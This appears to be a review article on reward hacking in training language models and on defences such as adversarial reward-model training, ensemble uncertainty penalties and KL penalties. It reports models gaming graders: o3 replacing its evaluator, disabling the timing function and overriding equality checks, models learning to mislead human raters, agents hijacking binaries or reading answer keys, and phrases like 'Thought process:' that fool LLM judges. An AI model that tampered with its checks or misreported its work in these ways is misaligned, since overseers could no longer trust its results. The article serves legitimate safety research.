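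They also say the Auditor does better than the retrained reward model because it monitors constantly, while retraining is a single repair that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor is fixed during the final training, so a policy could get around it too. More likely, the Auditor does better because it learned from many successive versions of the Hacker and can use information that the reward model's score leaves out.

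Three of the studies tested attackers who could adapt to the defence, each in a limited way. Bukharin and colleagues trained new attackers against each repaired reward model, but only with their original method. Tamber and colleagues searched directly against the hardened models and included one kind of edit that the training had left out. That attack still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Beigi and colleagues included the Auditor's output in the Hacker's reward, but they tested the final Auditor only in ordinary policy training, not against a new Hacker.

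ODIN, InfoRM and UMM-RM trained policies against their reward models, which tests those models to some extent, but did not build attacks tailored to each defence. The RRM policies had even less opportunity to search for exploits, because they learned from a fixed set of answers that the starting model had written.

In Go, defenders that did well against the attackers they had trained with still lost to new ones. The closest equivalent test for reward models would be to freeze the finished defence and give a new attacker a large budget and full knowledge of how the defence works. A gold judge that shares no data or parent model with the reward model would then need to identify which high-scoring answers are bad.

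## Experiments that penalise a reward model's uncertainty

A developer can lower a reward model's scores wherever they seem uncertain, instead of repairing the model. Uncertainty estimates failed as a defence for image classifiers once attackers tested them properly. For reward models, researchers usually train an ensemble and treat disagreement between its members as a sign of uncertainty. Penalising disagreement removes some reward hacking, because a policy can no longer gain much from one model's mistake, but it does little about mistakes the models share.

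### Turning several scores into one reward

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to R_k. The simplest combined reward is their mean, but one model that badly overrates an answer can still pull the mean up. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so a high reward requires a high score from every model. Another rule subtracts a multiple of the variance:

R = mean(Rᵢ) − λ · variance(Rᵢ),

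where λ sets the price of disagreement. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead. The table applies these rules to three invented answers to the same question, each scored by three models.

| Rule | Off-topic answer: 4, 4, −2 | Correct answer: 5, 4, 3 | Flattering wrong answer: 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
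| Mean minus half the variance | −2.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Minimum | −2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The cautious rules take up to 4 points off the off-topic answer, although two of the three models score it highly. The flattering answer loses no points, because all three models give it the same score. Its lead over the correct answer grows from 1 point when the rule is the mean to 2 points when it is the minimum.

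The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so one model might add 10 to its score for every answer to a particular question. That leaves the ranking by the mean unchanged, but the minimum would then almost never come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each preference pair to sum to zero.

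### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five full reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by attaching several final layers to one shared network, and uses the lowest of their scores as the reward. Because the members share nearly all their parameters, they should be more likely to make the same errors.

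A Bayesian last layer uses only one network and treats only the weights of its final linear layer as uncertain, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ. The score of an answer with internal features h then follows a normal distribution with mean m · h and variance hᵀΣh. Suppose there are two features, and the training data determine the first weight well (variance 0.01) but the second poorly (variance 1). An answer with features (3, 0) has a variance of 0.09, while one with features (3, 2) has a variance of 4.09. The penalty therefore falls on answers with features that were rare in the training data. If the first feature measures length and the labels favoured long answers, the penalty barely lowers the scores of answers that exploit this bias.

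*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) presents AdvPO, which also estimates uncertainty from the last-layer features of a single reward model. This requires the reward model's training data, which a developer using someone else's reward model may not have.

WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one network that takes no more compute to run than any of them. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, this improves robustness but loses the spread of scores that would indicate uncertainty. Averaging may cancel the quirks of individual models, but without that spread it cannot flag a suspicious answer. Eisenstein and colleagues add that this work covers only reward models built from the same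 pretrained network, which tend to be the least diverse.

### How much ensembles reduce overoptimisation

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on labels from a gold judge with 7 billion weights. Most of the reward models had 44 million weights, and the five in each ensemble used the same training data but different random seeds. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

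In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels and by about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance prevented overoptimisation, while taking the mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels.

The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced the gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. This suggests that the policy had been exploiting individual members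 and that the variance penalty largely prevented this.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with reward models trained on human preferences. For each model size, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models. These 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but any two with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

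Ensembles were more useful when their members had different pretraining. In one test of best-of-n selection, a larger judge model rated the selected summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble with different pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the judge's scores still fell in some runs, though least often with different pretraining. A second judge, which had not been trained on the same comparisons, detected more reward hacking than the first.

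Coste and colleagues may have got better results because their data differed. The same gold judge supplied the labels and measured success, so their evaluation could not reveal a bias that the reward models had learned from the judge.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five kinds of reward hacking that persisted even with their most diverse ensembles. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

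These tests averaged the five members' scores. Only three members encouraged lists when used alone, so a stricter rule for combining scores might have limited the use of lists. It would probably not have limited length, because every member encouraged longer responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

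Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error reduces an ensemble's value. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that figure above 2. In one test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be slightly too low, because the test used another model's scores in place of true quality, and noise in those scores looks like an error that all the judges share.

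They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal a shared error. Three judges would all give an answer a 5 if it deserved a 5, but also if it deserved a 1 and each judge overrated it by 4. Adding members to an ensemble doesn't correct a shared bias either. According to a proof in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, it converges on the policy that is best under the biased reward.

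### Guarantees when search is limited

Shared errors do less damage when the search is short. Suppose a policy draws K answers to a prompt and the ensemble's mean picks the winner. Apart from any constant offset for that prompt, the bound that Afrin and Shihab prove on how much the mean overrates the winner, on average, is

√(2v · log K),

where v measures the size of the errors that survive averaging. With v = 0.25, the bound is 1.3 points for 32 answers and 1.9 for 1,024. The selected answer's true quality falls short of the best available by at most twice this amount, on average.

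The formula assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal curve. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers by 26 points is a reason to doubt this. If a search adapts to earlier scores, the bound holds only if large errors stay this rare as the search proceeds, and policy training tends to make them more common.

A second guarantee does not assume a normal distribution, but it needs scores within a known range and an external check on quality. Afrin and Shihab tested it on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers. The resulting bound was valid but too loose to be useful, because the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance being bounded was typically around 0.017. Useful precision would require roughly 100,000 pairs.

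### Whether disagreement predicts bad answers

A penalty on disagreement makes sense only if reward models disagree more about answers they score wrongly. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this before most of the ensemble experiments. They used one reward model, trained on all the available human data, to label summaries, then trained ensembles on part of those labels. Because they knew the labelling model's exact probabilities, they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best.

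Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to select which real human labels to train on, up to 4,096 comparisons. Selecting the comparisons with the most disagreement worked no better than selecting at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because all of them came from one pretrained model. The later finding that different pretraining produces more disagreement fits this suspicion, but it does not establish that the extra disagreement tracks errors.

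How closely uncertainty tracks answer quality seems to depend on where the answers come from. Bukharin and colleagues compared two reward models' uncertainty with a gold judge's scores. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the starting policy, so uncertainty was almost unrelated to quality there. It was −0.70 on answers from their attacking policy, where the most uncertain answers tended to be the worst. They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding counterexamples, but that subtracting it from the reward throughout training may mostly add noise.

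The correlation of −0.70 probably overstates how well a penalty would work. The attack misses errors that the two models share, so the sample contained few bad answers that both models scored highly. The paper also uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the attacker's objective, R₁ − λR₂, which gives most of the weight to the second model. If the correlation was calculated using the attacker's objective, it may partly reflect the second model's ability to give bad answers low scores.

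*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simple grid worlds after discounting uncertain rewards. The method assumes that a reward's expected error is at most some increasing function of its uncertainty. A bad answer with scores of 5, 5 and 5 breaks that assumption, because the scores agree but are wrong. Results from grid worlds cannot show how often this happens with language reward models.

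### How strong the penalty should be

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They treat the reward r for an answer as a random quantity, which might be the score of a randomly chosen ensemble member. An imaginary adversary may then shift probability towards low rewards but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst average reward the adversary can achieve is

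−β · log E[e^(−r/β)].

The formula gives the mean when β is very large, because the adversary can then change almost nothing, and the minimum when β is close to zero. For the scores 4, 4 and −2, it gives 1.58 with β = 10, −0.91 with β = 1, and −1.89 with β = 0.1.

Reversing both signs gives an optimistic version, β · log E[e^(r/β)]. With β = 1, the same scores give 3.60. This version comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a reward r multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β). Averaging this factor over the possible rewards favours uncertain answers, because a high reward raises the average more than a low one reduces it. A straightforward Bayesian calculation can therefore encourage reward hacking unless the developer adds caution.

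If r follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the two versions simplify to

μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β).

The pessimistic one is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues propose this as a default so that developers need not tune λ, but they ran no experiments. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the formula gives λ = 50, whereas the settings that worked in practice for Coste and colleagues were values such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that tuning λ may have been compensating for poor uncertainty estimates, and that the variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%. The normal approximation can also make the penalty too large. With β = 1 and the variance estimate that Hahami and colleagues recommend, scores of 4, 4 and −2 from three models combine to −4, which is lower than any of the three.

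Experimental results conflict on which rule is best. Coste and colleagues found the cautious rules clearly better than the mean when labels were noisy, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* favours the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues usually found the mean best or close to it, and the minimum worse. The exception was summarisation with smaller reward models, where the cautious rules did slightly better. The cautious rules may therefore help most when the individual models are noisy.

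Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining five judges' scores and found no clear winner. They used each rule to select one of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The selected answer was correct for 10.0% of problems when the scores were averaged, and for between 7.5% and 10.8% under the other rules. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers solved a problem on only 3% of attempts, so moderate differences between the rules could easily have gone undetected.

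### Penalising unfamiliar answers

An answer can look suspicious even when every reward model likes it, if it is unlike the answers they normally see. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure this with a small network P that learns to predict the reward model's internal values T on typical answers. P should predict poorly on unusual ones, so they select the answer with the highest

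r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

They trained P on a policy's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without labels. The policy had 3 billion weights and wrote up to 512 answers to each test problem. The table shows the accuracy of the answers selected from 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
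|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With fewer answers, the reward model alone had reached 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3%, so the penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and did slightly better than stopping at the best number of answers. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how to correct a useful reward model, because the main one did worse than no reward model on BigBench-Hard.

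Part of the benefit may come from penalising unusual formatting. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution lacked the required answer format, which would have made it unusual whether or not it was correct. A more accurate predictor network led to slightly worse selections, apparently because it predicted the unusual answers well too.

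Selection also doesn't let a policy adapt. In reinforcement learning, a policy could learn to write bad answers that P predicts well, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) makes the training update more cautious. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage A is its score from the reward model minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If an error in the reward model's scores gives a bad answer a positive advantage, training reinforces that answer.

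Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse the sign. If h is the answer's vector of internal features and h̄ is the group's average, this distance is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies the advantage A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the amount of error the developer wants to guard against. With ε = 0.1, an answer with A = 0.5 and features 2 units from the average has Δ = 0.5/2 = 0.25 and keeps 60% of its advantage. An answer with A = 0.1 and features 4 units away has Δ = 0.1/4 = 0.025 and a multiplier of −3, so training discourages it even though the reward model favoured it. The method sets ε so that a chosen share of answers, 40% in one experiment, has a negative multiplier.

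The table shows how often a gold judge with 8 billion weights preferred the trained policy's output to a human-written reference text. Pythia and Qwen are families of language models. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
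| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

In Ono and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model, and with Pythia it did worse than no reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues had found that cautious ensembles always matched or beat single models. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, while Coste and colleagues used five, each as large as the single model they compared against. Larger members did not improve the Pythia result, so size is not the whole explanation. On instructions, the task closest to the one Coste and colleagues used, the ensemble beat the single model but ended barely above the starting policy.

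SignCert-PO was best in two of these three columns and in all three tests with larger policies (2.8 or 3 billion weights). The researchers used the gold judge's preferences to choose every method's settings, which a developer without such a judge could not do. With a KL penalty of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, so SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty.

An advantage's sign can be wrong even if small changes to the reward model don't flip it. If the reward model has firmly learned to score long answers highly, their advantages will be large and Δ may also be large. Much like a Bayesian last layer, the method should work best on judgements that are close or that depend on unusual features.

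### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Developers sometimes train a policy on recorded comparisons first, then against a learned reward. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more conservative first stage, which keeps the policy nearer its starting model, led to worse reward hacking in the second. Conservatism ought to have had the opposite effect, by keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable. They trained a Qwen policy with 14 billion weights at three levels of conservatism, then continued training it on mathematics problems against the mean of three small reward models. Their measure of reward-hacking damage rose with the level of conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146.

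Three runs are too few to establish a trend, since three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The more conservative policies also had a stronger KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage.

The measure itself is a problem, since a run could count as nearly harmless only because a starting value was close to zero. It divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy from the reward, and adds up the difference only when the reward is ahead. In the least conservative run, the difference fell to about −3 million, which suggests such a starting value.

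The proposed explanation does not fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservatism makes a policy's answers less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the three policies had almost the same entropy before the second stage, and the most conservative one produced the answers closest to that data. The proof in the paper's appendix also implies that entropy rises with conservatism, which contradicts their argument. Disagreement between the reward models did increase, from 1.80 to 2.09, so a real effect is possible. Testing it would take several runs at each level of conservatism, with the same KL penalty in the second stage.

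## How much of reward hacking these defences can reach

Adversarial training, architectural changes and uncertainty estimates can make a learned reward harder to fool, but they do little when the reward goes wrong for some other reason. Even if they produced a judge that never made a mistake about the input it receives, abstract rewards would be the only one of the six causes of reward hacking listed by Amodei and colleagues that it fully removed. Such a judge might also help with some hacks that have other causes, since real cases often have more than one.

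### Partially observed goals

A reward can depend only on what a sensor or a person observes, which may differ from what happened. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot from 2017 that was meant to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed. If this fools the people who label the training data, a reward model that predicts their judgements perfectly will reward it too. A second camera would help more than a more robust network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-game agent that faked success by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations in the game.

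People have a similar problem when they lack the time to check an answer properly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a language model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to judge it. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the raters' verdicts with answers chosen by people with no time limit in the first task, and with the results of a full set of unit tests in the second. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong answers.

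| Task | Reward used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training models on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but the percentages in the table are poor evidence of how often ordinary training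 leads models to do so.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that better labels would help more than a reward model that reproduces the raters' mistakes more reliably.

### Complicated systems

The more complex the program that calculates a reward, the more likely it is to contain a bug that an agent can exploit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code instead searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which that program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled a function that the scoring program needed to measure the running time, so the solution seemed almost infinitely fast.

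No neural network made a mistake here, so none of the three defences would have helped. Amodei and colleagues suggest ordinary engineering for such cases, including formal verification, practical testing and isolating the agent from the reward program.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests hacking was more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function.

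METR looked for hacks on RE-Bench by inspecting runs with unusually high scores, then checking every run on the types of task where it had found a hack. On HCAST, where scores are capped, another language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on an earlier model's runs, the methods found five hacks in total but agreed on only two, so the published rates may be too low. The rates also come from evaluations, so they show what o3 does when it can exploit a scorer but not how often its training rewarded it for doing so.

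The hacks did not come from misunderstanding the task. After o3 proposed one hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

### Abstract rewards

Making a neural network more robust would help most when the designer relies on it to recognise something that no simple program can check. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers noticed the failure because the answers suddenly became short and the policy moved far from its starting point.

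They then gave such phrases to a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 73.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9% and Claude 4 0.5%. Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote did not reliably help, as expected if the errors are systematic.

Adversarial training worked well on these phrases. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled each one as a wrong answer and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The judges trained on this mix accepted almost none of the test phrases, even though the added data contained none of them. But the larger judge still accepted a single comma as the answer to 5.1% of the questions in one dataset. The test also used a fixed list of phrases, and a policy trained against the new judges might find others that they accept.

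*Gaia2* (2026) reports another case from reinforcement learning. An agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which made a language-model judge accept wrong results. Adding a second check, on the style of the output, stopped this.

### Goodhart's law

A measure can track the designer's goal under ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once an agent optimises the measure. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly crashed and caught fire, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

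The game counted the points correctly, so a more robust scorer would have given the same reward. People could see the problem by watching the boat, and OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have prevented it. But learning the reward from feedback would introduce a neural network, and OpenAI warned that counterexamples could then create regions of high reward that correspond to no sensible goal. Robustness therefore becomes important when a designer uses a learned reward to correct a badly chosen one.

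### Feedback loops

Using a reward can change the quantity it is supposed to measure. Citing research on online advertising, Amodei and colleagues give the example of a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type. Suppose two equally good advertisements are each clicked on 2% of views on average, but one happens to get 25 clicks in its first 1,000 views and the other gets 15. The system then shows the first in larger type, which raises its click rate to 3%. Over the next 1,000 views it gets about 30 clicks and the other about 20, which seems to confirm that the first was better.

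A perfect predictor of clicks would not fix this, because the advertisement in larger type does attract more clicks. Showing each advertisement in both type sizes at random would separate the effect of type size from that of the advertisement's quality.

### Environmental embedding

An agent with enough access can alter how its reward is calculated. In one of METR's examples, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its solution with one that always reported success. In another, it changed how the programming language compares two values, so that any answer appeared to equal the correct one. Making an evaluator more robust doesn't help if the agent can replace it. Amodei and colleagues note that when a person supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

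Hacking coded checks can have wider effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack the company's own coding environments during reinforcement learning later behaved badly in unrelated situations.

### How often coded checks fail

Several audits from 2026 measure how easily agents can get round coded checks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested 1,860 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The researchers told three leading models to look for hacks without showing them the checking programs. A language-model judge, with people auditing its decisions, found hacks in 22% of the tasks. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the figure was 53% (47 of 89 tasks).

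*Terminal Wrench* (2026) classifies 3,632 successful hacks of such tasks. The table shows six of the categories.

| Type of hack | Number | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Follows the wording of the task but not its intent |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the checker's source code or answer key |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces or alters system tools or standard libraries |
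| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass |
| Input tampering | 322 | Changes data that the checker also uses |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Adds unused code to satisfy an automatic code check |

These figures measure how many tasks an agent could hack if it tried, not how often agents do so unprompted. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) gives some evidence on the latter. It identified 28 programming tasks whose tests Claude Sonnet 5.5 could pass with a wrong solution. Across 134 public benchmark submissions, success rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. Many submissions may therefore have passed with wrong solutions, although the tasks could also be easier in ways the ratings missed.

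Anthropic has measured how often its models hack coding problems that have no legitimate solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of these problems, and 20.0% when instructed not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Rates are probably lower on solvable problems, because a model can also solve those legitimately.

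None of these studies compares coded checks, learned judges and human judges on the same tasks, so it is unclear which kind of grader agents exploit most often. The studies do show that many hacks work without a neural network making a mistake.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Even a very accurate learned reward can leave some room for hacking. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and the true reward hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. With J for a policy's average total reward, this means that there are policies π and π′ such that

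J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, the proxy is safe, because a policy that scores higher on the proxy must clean at least one more of the two counted rooms, which makes up for not cleaning the kitchen.

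Suppose the robot can also act at random. If it cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. The worse policy gets the higher proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the reward depends only on the current step, and that the available policies include at least one policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all the available policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies with equal reward lie on flat surfaces. If the surfaces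 for the two rewards are not parallel, they cross, and the two rewards rank some policies near the crossing in opposite orders.

The result still holds for nearly optimal policies alone. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

A learned reward will almost never match the true reward exactly, so making it more robust cannot meet this standard. But a proxy fails the standard if any reversal exists, however little harm it does and whether or not training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. A defence could prevent most of the damage and still leave a proxy hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit the available policies or the amount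 of optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The usual limit on optimisation is the KL penalty, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when it is enough in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true quality and X is the error. Whether the penalty is enough depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0.

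Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the starting policy, so an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A new policy that raises this probability to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the new policy instead makes errors above 100,000 happen 0.01% of the time, it still gains at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0024. The same gain can therefore come with almost no divergence if the errors are rare and large enough.

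This does not work when the errors have a light tail. For example, if the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same two changes have KL divergences of 9.9 and 10.0.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any KL limit, however small, some policy within it achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy may be no better than the starting one. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They proved only that such policies exist, and training might not find them.

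They also proved that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without bound. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose quality is normally distributed and large errors occur only for answers of middling quality. Selecting for higher and higher scores then gives answers of average quality, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

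Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models on 30,000 random token sequences, and one of them also on 16,000 sequences from a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for high-scoring strings. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.026 points at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for that much divergence.

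Later attacks exposed much larger errors, such as gibberish that scored 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. The penalty still outweighs these errors if the starting policy is unlikely enough to produce such text.

Reward hacking does not require heavy tails either. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' training run could give only 0 or 1, and training still collapsed. As Kwa and colleagues point out, the decline in gold reward in earlier experiments also suggests that errors depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

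### The case for robust helper models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for aligning AI depend on robustness, because they use helper models to train or check a main system. A helper that the main system can exploit may approve bad behaviour. The risk depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when a policy trains on a learned reward, because finding the helper's errors directly increases the reward. It rates the risk as low to medium when a model imitates human demonstrations or when a helper only audits a finished system.

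The argument relies on the poor record of defences for image classifiers and Go programs. In 2023, FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if the system still made some errors.

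Even so, FAR.AI preferred research on alignment methods that still work when their helper systems are vulnerable, rather than putting most effort into robustness, because robustness had already received a lot of attention with modest results.

### Whether training is a weak attacker

One reply is that an ordinary training algorithm uses a much less sophisticated search than the attacks in security research. Developers can also collect fresh human labels when a policy starts to exploit the reward model, and use a KL penalty to slow the exploitation. FAR.AI concedes that the attacker may be a fairly unsophisticated optimisation process, and that developers can correct the reward model by updating it during training, provided that people notice the problem in time and are not fooled themselves.

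The most direct test comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, using language models as judges and no KL penalty. For each kind of fake answer, such as "{" or "Thought process:", they calculated its exposure before training:

exposure = 256 · p · f.

With 256 answers per training step, a trick earns an average of 256pf rewards per step, where p is the share of the policy's answers that use the trick and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted on 90% of problems earns about 2.3 rewards per step.

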